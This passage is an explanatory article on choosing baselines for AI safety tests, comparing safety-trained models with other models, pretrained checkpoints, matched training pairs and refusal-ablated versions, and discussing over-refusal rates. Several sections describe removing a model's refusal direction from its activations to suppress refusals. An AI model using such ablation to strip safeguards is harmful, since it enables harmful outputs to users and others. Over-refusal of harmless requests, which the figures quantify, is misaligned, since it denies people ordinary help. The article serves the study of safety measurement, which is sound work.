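# Self-ablated baselines and external reference models in AI safety testing

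## What a baseline in a safety test is meant to show

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. To find out its effect on a particular model, testers compare the model with a baseline, which is a version without the safety training. This kind of test is called a safety diagnostic, and it should show what the safety training does, using either the model's answers or the activations inside the network. The original model is the safety-trained model under test, before anyone modifies it.

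The ideal baseline would be a copy of the original model that had all the same training except the safety training. Developers rarely release such a copy, and often never make one. Testers therefore use substitutes, each of which differs from that copy in some way unrelated to safety.

### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained checkpoint continues text fluently but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, then trains it on requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, the developer collects several answers to the same prompt, has a person or another model rate them, and trains the model towards the higher-rated ones. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 into an assistant,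 follows this order.

Developers mostly add safety training during fine-tuning and preference tuning, as harmful requests paired with refusals, but they can add it earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a mixture of safety and general reasoning data between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why, then mixes those into the pretraining data. A checkpoint labeled "pretrained" can therefore already have had safety training.

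A refusal is an answer that declines the request. The unsafe rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The refusal and unsafe rates don't have to add up to 100%, because an answer can count as both or neither. In *SafeEvo* (2026), Llama-3-8B refused 55.4% of harmful requests and gave unsafe answers to 48.4%, so some answers counted as both. This can happen when an answer opens by declining and then complies, since the refusal classifier checked only the first 150 characters. An instruction-tuned Mistral model refused 35.9% and answered 42.1% unsafely, so at least 22% of its answers were neither.

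A model can also easily get a low unsafe rate by refusing everything. When Zhao and colleagues mid-trained a model on unsafe prompts alone, the unsafe rate fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general performance dropped. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as how to kill a Python process, because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, a common benchmark for over-refusal, combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones in similar language.

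All these rates depend on both the model and how it is prompted. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the pretrained model Olmo-3-7B gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe XSTest requests when its answer began with "Okay", but to 0.2% when a paragraph break came before the same word. Results from two models tested with different openings are therefore hardly comparable.

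### Why one score is not enough

In two separate runs, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained checkpoint of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Half of the training examples concerned safety and half were general. The reasoning in the examples came from the small model itself in one run and from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the other. Both resulting models had an average unsafe rate of 17.2% across seven benchmarks.

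In two runs on general examples alone, the model trained on its own reasoning had an unsafe rate of 26.3%, and the one trained on Claude's had 37.3%. Adding the safety examples lowered these rates by 9.1 and 20.1 percentage points, to 17.2% in both cases. Anyone who saw only the final score would conclude that the safety examples had worked equally well in both models.

Comparing scores within a single model does not show the effect of safety training either. If a safety-trained model serves Thai speakers worse than English speakers, it may have been worse at Thai before the training. For this reason, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared each model with an unaligned counterpart before drawing conclusions about how safety training affects different languages.

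Testers use four kinds of baseline:

- a different model altogether, preferably one with little or no safety training;
- the original model's own pretrained checkpoint, from before instruction tuning;
- a counterpart trained to do the same work without the safety part, either as one half of a matched training pair (two models trained alike except for the safety data or objective) or as a developer's helpful-only model, which learned to follow instructions but not to refuse;
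- the original model itself with its refusal mechanism removed or suppressed, which is a self-ablated baseline, though papers mostly write "abliterated" or "refusal-ablated".

Everything on this list except the self-ablated baseline is an external reference model, meaning a separately trained model or a checkpoint from another point in training.

### The error in each comparison

Let Y(s, z) be the result of a test, such as an unsafe rate. The safety state, s, is 1 if the model had safety training and 0 if it did not. Everything else about the model is z, including its architecture, size, pretraining data, other fine-tuning data and the software that runs it. The random seed is also part of z, because it can affect results. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's average benchmark score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across three seeds.

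If the original model has the other properties z1, its score is Y(1, z1), and the effect of its safety training is

Y(1, z1) − Y(0, z1).

The tester can measure Y(1, z1). For most released models nobody can measure Y(0, z1), because that model does not exist. An external reference model supplies Y(0, z0) instead, the score of a model without safety training whose other properties are z0. Adding and subtracting Y(0, z1) shows what the tester then gets:

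Y(1, z1) − Y(0, z0) = [Y(1, z1) − Y(0, z1)] + [Y(0, z1) − Y(0, z0)].

The first bracket is the safety effect. The second is the error, which contains the effect of every other difference between the models. The error is zero if z0 equals z1, or if the remaining differences happen to cancel out or not affect the test.

*Tulu 3* has the numbers for a worked example because its developers trained the 8-billion-parameter model both with and without the safety datasets. On their safety score, where higher is better, the model got 93.1 with those datasets and 74.7 without them, so the safety data added 18.4 points. Most other skills stayed about the same. *Tulu 3* also lists three models of the same size that were fine-tuned from Llama 3.0 or 3.1 with other recipes. Using each as the baseline gives the following.

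| Baseline for Tülu 3 8B | Its safety score | Observed difference | Effect of the safety data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 without safety datasets | 74.7 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 0 (by construction) |
| Tülu 2 | 70.7 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.0 |
| MAmmoTH2 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 18.4 | 26.9 |
| RLHFlow SFT V2 | 43.5 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 31.2 |

These are close relatives by the standards of the field, yet two of the three would make the safety data look more than twice as effective as it was. The table also makes an assumption in their favour, that the other recipes contained no safety data. Testers usually cannot check this for commercially released models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) notes that the alignment data of such models is undisclosed and that their behaviour varies widely, with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complying with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. A tester who uses such a model as the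 baseline does not know its z and does not really know its s.

The error can make safety training look either more or less effective than it was. The pretrained checkpoint of Qwen3-1.7B had an unsafe rate of 30.4%, and both of the fine-tuned models above improved on it by 13.2 points. That figure overstates the effect of safety training on the model trained on its own reasoning, because general fine-tuning alone had already lowered the rate by 4.1 points. It understates the effect on the model trained on Claude's reasoning, because general fine-tuning had raised the rate by 6.9 points, and the safety examples had to reverse that increase before any improvement showed.

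A self-ablated baseline avoids this problem by keeping z nearly fixed. The tester takes the finished model and removes what makes it refuse, typically a direction in its activations, with no second training run. But the ablated model did have safety training, and so it is not a model with s = 0. Its comparison comes out as

Y(1, z) − Y(ablated) = [Y(1, z) − Y(0, z)] + [Y(0, z) − Y(ablated)].

The error here has two sources, residual safety and collateral change. Residual safety is safety behaviour that survives the ablation. For example, *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that models pretrained on several kinds of safety data still refused more harmful requests after ablation than other models did. Collateral change is any effect of the ablation besides removing safety behaviour, such as making the model worse at following instructions.

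When a test measures the unsafe rate, residual safety makes the safety training look weaker than it was, because the supposedly unprotected baseline is still partly protected. Collateral change can bias the comparison in either direction. An ablated model that has lost some coherence may fail to produce a usable harmful answer, which also hides part of the safety effect. On a mathematics test, the same damage would make the original model look good by comparison, and a tester might wrongly report that safety training improves arithmetic. The two errors can also cancel out, so a plausible overall result does not prove that either one is small.

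Yoon and colleagues measured unsafe rates in English before and after ablation. Llama-3.3-70B went from 7.9% to 30.5%, and Google's Gemma-3-27B from 5.4% to 83.8%. The rates are consistent with two explanations for Llama's smaller increase: its safety training may have had less unsafe behavior to suppress, or the ablation may have left more of that training in place.

### What training changed and what the mechanism does

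People who ask what safety training does to a model may be asking either of two questions. Trained references address how the finished model differs from the one the developer would have had without the safety data. Ablation addresses what the refusal mechanism contributes to the finished model's answer to a given request. People often confuse the two questions, and then treat a disagreement between the methods as a sign that one of them has failed.

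The answers can reasonably differ because safety training may teach a model to give vaguer instructions or add warnings as well as to refuse. A comparison with a trained counterpart captures all of these effects, whereas ablation may remove the refusals but leave the vagueness.

Refusals can also come from something other than the safety data. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the larger Qwen3-8B trained on its own reasoning had an unsafe rate of 12.6% with safety examples in the mix and 11.6% with general examples only. On seven benchmarks of at most 300 prompts each, a gap of one point is hard to tell from chance, so this comparison shows no detectable effect from the safety examples. Yet the model gives a harmful answer to only about one harmful request in eight. If a tester ablated its refusals and the unsafe rate rose to 60%, that would show that the refusal mechanism prevents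 many harmful answers, but it would not show that the safety examples had contributed to it.

What counts as an error also depends on the question. For the historical question, residual safety is an error because the aim was a model without any safety training. It is not an error for someone who only wants to know what the ablated mechanism was doing, because the remaining safe behaviour did not depend on that mechanism. Collateral change is a problem for both questions.

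*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's safety state by whether its refusal behaviour is intact or ablated. This definition is narrower than s above because it concerns only the mechanism. Li and colleagues compared Gemma 4 31B with a publicly released ablated version on 177 requests to repair vulnerable Java code. The original produced a usable patch for 29.9% of them and the ablated version for 67.8%. This is the relevant comparison for a security team choosing between those two models, but it is weak evidence about what Google's safety data did during training. Li and colleagues say that theirs is not "a perfectly isolated causal alignment intervention".

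### What takes the place of the safety data

More than one model fits the description "the same model without safety training", which Y(0, z) has stood for so far. Removing the safety examples from a training mix either makes the mix smaller or requires other examples to fill the gap.

In causal inference, "the effect of an intervention" has no single value when the intervention comes in several versions that lead to different outcomes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make this point about prompt edits in *Compared to What?*. A tester who wants to change only a patient's gender in a medical question can swap pronouns or state the gender outright. Each wording is a different version of the edit, and a model may react to the wording as well as to the gender. The same argument applies fairly directly to training data.

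There are at least three ways to train a baseline without safety training. The Tülu 3 developers removed the safety datasets from the mix. Yoon and colleagues, in their own small matched training pair, replaced 20,000 safety examples with 20,000 ordinary instructions. A developer could also keep the harmful prompts and pair them with compliant answers, which would bring the baseline closer to a helpful-only model. This third baseline would presumably have the highest unsafe rate, so comparing the same safety-trained model with it would give the largest "effect of safety training".

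Even separating safety data from other data requires judgment. In the fine-tuning runs by Zhao and colleagues, the general examples included reasoning that followed a fixed scheme, which covered the possible consequences of an answer. A model that has practised thinking about consequences on harmless questions may well do the same on harmful ones. The tester has to decide whether a run on such examples counts as training without safety data, and state that decision.

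Yang and colleagues list the remedies that causal inference offers: specify the intervention more narrowly, show that the result holds across several versions, or work out when an average over versions still means something. Trying more versions of a prompt is easy, but each new version of a model requires a training run, so in practice testers mostly have to specify the intervention narrowly. Somebody else could check the claim that "removing the safety datasets from Tülu 3's fine-tuning mix lowered its safety score by 18.4 points", but not the claim that "safety training raises the safety score by 18.4 points", because the second leaves out what the model would have learned instead.

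## Comparing with a different model or with the pretrained checkpoint

The quickest way to get a baseline is to download either another released model that seems to refuse less or the pretrained checkpoint of the model under test. The tester then gives the same requests to the baseline and the model under test. Either choice of baseline introduces the error described in the previous section. An unrelated model can differ from the model under test in any respect. The pretrained checkpoint has the same architecture and pretraining, but has had none of the training that comes after pretraining (post-training).

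### What separates two released models

In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven released models, with between 8 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, on harmful requests in Chinese and English. On the easier of the two test sets, which mixes plain requests with simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), unsafe rates ranged from 2% to 33%. A tester who used one of these models as the baseline for another could therefore report an "effect of safety training" between minus 31 and plus 31 percentage points, depending on the pair.

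In many comparisons, part of such a gap comes from software outside the model. Companies that offer a model as a service often add filters on requests or answers, and a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's request. Suppose two models would each give harmful answers to 30% of a set of requests, and one provider's filter stops two thirds of those answers. The measured unsafe rates are then 30% and 10%, although the safety training was equally effective in both. Li, Huang and colleagues avoided this by running all eleven models on their own machines with no filters and no system prompt. They also turned off extended reasoning, the working-out that some models write before they answer, in every model except OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, where it can't be turned off. A low unsafe rate for that model could therefore come from its reasoning as much as from its safety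 training.

The chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, also affects how often a model refuses, and each developer has its own. Pythia-12B, a pretrained model with public training data and no safety training, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain template that labels the speakers "User" and "Assistant". With a system prompt that describes a polite and helpful AI assistant, the same model refused all of them, often by claiming that it did not understand or could not help. This check appears in the discussion under *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a research post by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024).

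Post-training recipes differ in ways that have little to do with safety but still change a safety score. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned the pretrained checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the answers to the harmful requests. The model trained on answers that explained the danger without a stock apology complied with 71% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 39% for the model trained on answers that put a stock refusal before each explanation. Both models complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark, though on a second benchmark the model trained without stock refusals complied slightly more often (6% against 2%).

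The researchers then replaced the refusal before each explanation with "Thank you for asking!" The phrase has nothing to do with safety, yet compliance with harmless prompts fell from 71% to 44%. Any repeated opening seems to encourage the model to react to alarming words in a request rather than to its meaning. If two developers used the same harmful requests and explanations but different response styles, their models' scores on an over-refusal test could differ by 27 points.

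Pretraining data has more indirect effects. Li, Huang and colleagues found that models generally gave more unsafe answers in Chinese than in English, and more in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges. The safer of two models in English may therefore be the less safe one in Chinese, just because it was trained on less Chinese text. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent cannot explain it, whether or not it was trained to refuse.

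A model's architecture limits what a tester can compare it with. A tester cannot subtract one model's activations from another's if their layers have different widths. Even with equal widths, the same coordinate means different things in two networks trained separately. Next-token probabilities are also hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, because the models don't share a list of possible tokens. Finally, small models often don't produce a usable answer.

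### Answers that are neither safe nor harmful

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on four safety benchmarks and a test of social bias. For the safety benchmarks they used an automated judge and put its verdicts on a common scale: 0 for a harmful answer, 1 for a safe one and 0.5 for one that was ambiguous or irrelevant. If S is the share of safe answers and A the share of ambiguous ones, the mean score is

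S + A/2.

A model that answers every request with gibberish therefore scores 0.5. A fluent model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and complies with the rest scores 0.4, so it looks less safe than the gibberish model.

GPT-4o, the judge, marked 55% of the answers from 16 of the models as ambiguous on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. It marked 6% as ambiguous on Simple Safety Tests, which consists of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests. Shaik and colleagues then recalculated the rankings several times, counting ambiguous answers as safe, as harmful, or as something in between, or leaving them out. The average gap between a model's best and worst rank was 7.4 places on HarmBench and less than one place on Simple Safety Tests.

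They also found characteristics of the 26 models that correlated with high scores or with ambiguous answers.

| Characteristic | Correlation with share of ambiguous answers | Correlation with mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| Number of attention heads | −0.42 | −0.25 |
| Number of parameters | −0.27 | 0.10 |
| Vocabulary size | 0.08 | 0.67 |

Shaik and colleagues conclude that model characteristics track the share of ambiguous answers more closely than they track the mean score. This holds for instruction tuning and size, although with only 26 models the correlations for size could easily be chance. Across all thirteen characteristics, however, six correlated more strongly with ambiguity and seven with the mean score. The largest correlation was between vocabulary size and the mean score. A large vocabulary presumably does not make a model refuse, but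 newer model families tend to have larger vocabularies, so the correlation probably reflects who made the model and when. Both sets of correlations matter when choosing a baseline, because a tester could attribute a difference in score to safety training when it comes from fluency or model generation.

The natural remedy is to report ambiguous answers separately, as Shaik and colleagues recommend, or to score usefulness alongside safety, as Li, Huang and colleagues do. Their judge uses a checklist for each prompt that lists the specific harms to look for and the exceptions. It rates usefulness separately from 0 to 3, and a bare refusal gets 1. One of their prompts asks for a warm, humorous guide to inhaling the gas from whipped-cream canisters. GPT-OSS-120B briefly refused, while Kimi-K2.6 described the sensation but put the nerve damage first. The judge rated both answers safe, so an unsafe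 rate does not distinguish them.

Testers should also keep the judge fixed. Li, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the judge moved attack success rates by nearly 30 percentage points. If the original model's score comes from one paper and the baseline's from another, the use of different judges could account for the whole difference between the scores.

### Do safety scores follow capability?

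If more capable models score better on safety tests regardless of their safety training, a weak baseline will make any strong model look well trained. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* named this concern and warned that developers could present gains in general capability as gains in safety, because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with both.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures, from work on a safety training method for reasoning models. Before applying the method, the researchers tested three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. DeepSeek made this family by training Qwen models on the output of its R1 model. Higher is better in every column.

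| Parameters | Average of five capability tests | Safety on StrongREJECT | Safety on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 32.9 | 56.0 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 52.1 | 53.2 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 76.7 | 56.0 |

On StrongREJECT, which here consists of undisguised harmful requests, the largest model scored 44 points higher than the smallest. A tester who used the smallest model as a baseline for the largest would attribute the difference to safety training, when it may come mostly from size. On WildJailbreak, which consists of jailbreak prompts, the three models scored nearly the same, so the baseline's capability would hardly have mattered.

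Three models are too few to show why. Capability may help a model recognise an openly harmful request but do little against a disguised one. The Qwen models that DeepSeek started from may also have differed in how much they refused. Among the 26 small models, the number of parameters had no clear relationship with the mean safety score. The link between capability and safety scores seems to depend on the benchmark and the range of models, so a tester cannot assume that one correction works everywhere. Choosing a baseline of similar capability helps, but it does not remove the other differences between the models.

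### The checkpoint before post-training

Using the original model's pretrained checkpoint removes many of these problems, since the two share an architecture, tokenizer, size and pretraining data. The remaining error comes from what the model learned in post-training apart from safety, such as following instructions, keeping to the chat template, adopting an assistant's tone and stopping when the answer is complete.

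Instruction following causes the most trouble. For a pretrained checkpoint, an answer is only one of many ways in which a text can continue after a request. The checkpoint may repeat the request, add more requests like it or drift into another subject. Whether this looks like safety depends on what the tester counts. Take some invented results for 100 harmful requests:

| | Refusals | Harmful answers | Neither |
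|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Pretrained checkpoint | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Post-training improved safety by 70 points measured by the refusal rate, but by 25 points measured by the unsafe rate. Most of the difference comes from the 50 unusable continuations, which count the same as compliance in the refusal rate and the same as safe behaviour in the unsafe rate.

The tester could leave out the unusable answers. Of the checkpoint's 50 usable answers, 30 were harmful (60%), compared with 5 of the original model's 95 (about 5%). But the requests the checkpoint handled may be the simpler ones, in which case the two percentages cover different kinds of request.

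Instruction tuning can make a model both more dangerous and more useful, because the tuned model produces answers instead of unusable text. This may partly explain why general fine-tuning raised the unsafe rate in one of the runs by Zhao and colleagues.

Giving the checkpoint a template that suits it reduces the problem, but the two models then no longer receive the same prompt. Kissane and colleagues found that the checkpoint of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when they used Gemma's official chat template, which is a failure unrelated to safety. When they altered the template slightly, the checkpoint answered sensibly enough to test. However, using different templates could itself make the models behave differently, since the results for Pythia show that a prompt can change a model's behaviour.

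### Checkpoints that already refuse

A pretrained checkpoint would still refuse some harmful requests even if it were perfectly fluent. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three pretrained checkpoints and to a chat model made from each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The checkpoints refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the checkpoints were not refusing at random.

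One objection is that these checkpoints may already have had something like safety training. Lawrence Chan, who commented on the post, pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Alibaba had trained Qwen2 partly on instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and Chan suspected something similar of Qwen 1.5, the version used in the experiment. Web pages from after November 2022 also contain many refusals that people copied from ChatGPT.

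The third checkpoint, Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, partly answers this. Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT came out, yet the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Chan then withdrew his endorsement of the comment, though he still thought filtering and synthetic data probably explain much of the polish in newer checkpoints' refusals. LLaMA's refusals were indeed short and blunt, while its chat model, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations.

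A model may learn some refusal from ordinary text alone. Another commenter noted that assistants in human writing often decline harmful instructions, and the template labels the speaker as an assistant. If the template labelled the speaker "henchman" instead, the model would presumably refuse less often.

The rates deserve some caution because Kissane and colleagues tested only three models and note that small edits to the prompt can change a checkpoint's answers a lot. LLaMA 1's answers also included what they call "incompetent refusals", which state that the model does not understand the request or cannot fulfill it. A search for opening phrases can count these answers as refusals, although they may reflect the model's weakness more than any reaction to the request's harmfulness.

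How much this matters for the baseline depends on where the refusals came from. If the checkpoint learned to refuse from novels and web forums, the same model without safety training, Y(0, z) in the notation of the previous section, would have been trained on the same text, so these refusals belong in the baseline. If they came from safety filtering or from synthetic dialogues in the pretraining data, the checkpoint has already had part of the treatment, and the comparison understates the effect of the developer's safety work. For most released checkpoints, nobody outside the company can tell which case applies.

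### Moving a refusal direction from one model to the other

A pretrained checkpoint and the chat model trained from it could both refuse a request, but through different mechanisms. Researchers test this with a refusal direction, which is a direction in the model's activations whose removal reduces refusals. They usually estimate it as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones.

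Kissane and colleagues found that the refusal direction from the chat models of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 also worked in the pretrained checkpoints. Adding it made the checkpoints refuse more, and removing it nearly eliminated their refusals. The researchers concluded that, for these two models, chat training had strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, made the transfer the other way. They estimated a refusal direction in each checkpoint, removed it from the instruction-tuned model and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts. For comparison, they also removed that model's own direction.

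| Instruction-tuned model | Refusal rate, unmodified | Without the checkpoint's direction | Without its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

In Gemma, removing the checkpoint's direction had about a ninth of the effect of removing the model's own. In Llama, the difference was three prompts out of a hundred, which could be chance. In Qwen, removing the checkpoint's direction had almost nine tenths of the effect.

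Du and colleagues conclude that none of the checkpoint directions transfers successfully. The Qwen row fits this conclusion poorly, because the checkpoint's direction was good at removing Qwen's refusals. It was much weaker at producing them, which supports the conclusion better. When they added the checkpoint's direction to Qwen's activations on harmless prompts, refusals rose from 0.03 to 0.27, whereas the model's own direction raised them to 0.68.

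It is unclear why Qwen is the exception. Its checkpoint accepts the chat template, so the researchers could estimate both directions from prompts in much the same format. For Gemma and Llama, they used different templates for the checkpoint, which could explain part of the mismatch. Alternatively, Qwen's pretraining data may have included so much instruction data that post-training had less to change. Testing all the models with one template could help separate these explanations.

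The two studies' results for Gemma could both be right if post-training kept the checkpoint's old mechanism and added to it. The chat model's direction would then work in the checkpoint because something there already responds to it, while the checkpoint's direction would barely affect the chat model, whose refusals depend on more than the checkpoint had. In the experiments by Kissane and colleagues, the LLaMA 1 checkpoint's direction also failed to remove refusals from Vicuna.

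Another result for Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the addition comes largely from post-training. Du and colleagues estimated a direction in Tülu 3's fine-tuned version of the same checkpoint and removed it from Meta's instruction-tuned model. The refusal rate fell from 0.98 to 0.36, a far larger drop than removing the checkpoint's direction produced. The two models share only the checkpoint, so their separate post-training recipes seem to have produced similar directions.

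A tester who wants to remove the refusal mechanism from a finished model cannot rely on a direction from its pretrained checkpoint. A low reading along that direction in the finished model also doesn't establish that there is little refusal activity.

### Comparing probabilities token by token

Instead of judging finished answers, a tester can compare the probabilities that the two models give to each next token. This avoids the problem of unusable text, because both models read the same answer and neither has to write one. Let x be the request and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> the part of the answer before position t. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at that position is

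D<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>v</sub> p(v | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) · log [ p(v | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) / q(v | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) ],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p is the probability under the safety-trained model (the "aligned" model, in most papers) and q the probability under the pretrained checkpoint. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely. It becomes large when the safety-trained model favours tokens to which the checkpoint gives a low probability.

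*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) popularised comparing an aligned model with its pretrained checkpoint, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat with Llama-2-7B. *ShallowDefend* (2026) sums up the resulting view that the aligned model departs from the pretrained one almost only in the first few tokens of the answer. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), this is because training has to make the answer open with a refusal, but a pretrained model will continue that opening as a refusal anyway, so training has little to change in the later tokens. A small divergence late in a refusal therefore does not show that the rest of the answer is unprotected, since the two models may be continuing the refusal in the same way.

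A large divergence is just as easy to misread. Suppose that, on a harmful request, the checkpoint opens with a refusal with probability 0.1 and the safety-trained model with probability 0.9, and that both otherwise open with "Sure". With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.9 · log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76.

In a second example, a user asks for a pancake recipe. The checkpoint opens with "Sure" with probability 0.1 and "Ingredients" with probability 0.9, and the safety-trained model has these probabilities reversed. The divergence is again 1.76. The formula uses only the tokens' probabilities, not their meanings, so a new refusal and a new habit of politeness can produce the same divergence.

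*ShallowDefend* trained a model to assess each request before deciding whether to answer. Both this model and an unaligned counterpart diverged sharply from the pretrained model at the first token and throughout the response. This large divergence reflected the format, since the pretrained model starts to answer immediately. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned models was instead spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. A tester with only the pretrained checkpoint for comparison could not have found this second pattern.

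A small divergence can indicate more safety or less, depending on the reference model. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) studies models that lose some of their safety when fine-tuned for another purpose, and measures how far each one diverges from the model before fine-tuning. A small divergence in the first tokens went with more safety, because the fine-tuned model had moved less from the original model, whose safety it was supposed to keep. When the reference is a pretrained checkpoint, people usually read a small divergence as a sign of weak safety training.

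Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six instruction-tuned models on safety reasoning from seven reasoning models, some larger and some smaller than the models being trained. They then compared each trained model with the instruction-tuned model it came from. Unsafe answers tended to have a lower average divergence, meaning they were closer to what the starting model would have written. The researchers therefore sampled eight answers to each prompt and used the divergence to pick one, expecting the answer furthest from the starting model to be the safest.

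Successful attacks fell by 17% to 32% across three safety benchmarks. But performance also fell by about 30% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by about 36% on part of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A mathematics problem contains nothing to refuse, so high divergence on these prompts was unrelated to safety and selected worse answers. Pathmanathan and Huang call the measure noisy because most tokens in an answer don't affect whether it is safe. They got a better trade-off by comparing activations.

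### What general prompts add

A tester can learn more by computing the divergence on general prompts as well and subtracting:

mean D on harmful prompts − mean D on general prompts.

If training changed only format and tone, the difference between the two averages should be close to zero. If it mainly changed the response to harm, the first average should be clearly higher, which would be better evidence of a safety-related change than a high value on harmful prompts alone.

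When the reference is a pretrained checkpoint, divergence will usually be high on general prompts too, because instruction tuning changes the opening of nearly every answer. This may make a real safety effect hard to see.

The choice of general prompts also matters. Harmful requests differ from requests for pancake recipes in subject, tone and often length, and a developer may have trained the model to be more careful about medicine or law for reasons unrelated to refusals. The harmless prompts in XSTest are a closer comparison because their wording resembles that of harmful ones. If the divergence is high on the harmful prompts and low on these, the change probably concerns harm itself. If it is high on both, the model may have learned to over-refuse, or post-training may have changed its answers to all prompts worded that way. The tester would have to read some answers to tell which.

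### Questions that call for an external reference

An external reference is the right baseline when the question is also about the external model. A company choosing between two assistants wants to know which one gives its own users fewer harmful answers and more useful ones. It does not need to know whether the safety data, the size of the model or a filter made the difference. It should leave each provider's filters and system prompt on, since its users will get the whole product. Li, Huang and colleagues did the opposite, which suited their different purpose. The same reasoning applies to a developer comparing a new release with an old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and o3, as long as the conclusion is about the releases and not about one part of their training.

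The pretrained checkpoint is the right baseline for questions about post-training as a whole. For example, a team that has turned a public checkpoint into an assistant may want to know whether the assistant is more dangerous than the checkpoint. To answer this, the team does not need to separate the effects of instruction tuning and safety training. If the checkpoint gives few harmful answers because it rarely answers at all, that is relevant to the risk rather than a measurement error.

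Pretrained checkpoints are also useful as a common starting point. *Refuse without Refusal* starts from them so that earlier instruction tuning does not interfere with its comparison. It bases its conclusions on differences between the trained models and does not use the checkpoint as the model without safety training.

Finally, testers can use an unrelated model to check the test itself. When the original model refuses a request, testers cannot tell whether the request would ever lead to a harmful answer, or whether the judge would recognise one. A single model that complies lets them answer both questions, however much it differs from the original.

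## Reference models trained with and without safety data

A tester who can train models can make a matched training pair instead of looking for a substitute. The tester trains two copies of the same checkpoint with the same recipe, except for one slice of the data or one objective. Both models share an architecture and pretraining, and both learn to follow instructions and keep to the chat template. In the earlier notation, the pair supplies Y(1, z) and something close to Y(0, z).

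The two models in a pair also need the same learning rate, number of passes over the data and stage of training. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on a set of its own reasoning, its unsafe rate was 22.8%. When they used the same set for mid-training instead, the rate was 7.5%. Mid-training taught the model to predict every token, including those in the user's request, whereas fine-tuning taught it to predict only the assistant's reply. If one model got its safety examples in mid-training and the other got ordinary examples in fine-tuning, the tester would be comparing training methods as well as kinds of data.

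The two models in a pair can also differ in part of their pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, keeping only the safest text raised the unsafe rate from 38.8% to 43.8%, so a tester can't assume which model will be safer.

### What fills the gap

A reference model trained without the safety data has a smaller training mix, so it takes fewer steps and may be worse at everything, including giving usable harmful answers. If ordinary examples replace the safety data, the reference model gets more ordinary training than the safety-trained model.

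Zhao and colleagues replaced the safety examples with general ones. Their mixed fine-tuning set contained 5,000 safety and 5,000 general examples, and their general-only set contained 10,000 general examples. A difference between the resulting models could therefore come from the missing safety examples or from the doubled number of general ones. When Qwen3-4B trained on its own reasoning, its utility (the average of seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following) was 65.6% with the mixed set and 59.4% with the general-only set, although one might expect extra general examples to make a model more useful. Attributing the higher score to the safety data assumes that the extra general examples did no harm.

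The data that replaces the safety data can also differ from it in ways unrelated to safety. In the small pair of models that Yoon and colleagues trained, the safety examples were all in English, but the ordinary examples that replaced them covered several languages, so the two models also differed in how much English they were trained on.

A tester with enough computing power can train both versions of the reference model, one with the gap left empty and one with it filled. If the two score about the same, the choice of filler probably doesn't matter for that test.

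### Why one run of each model is not enough

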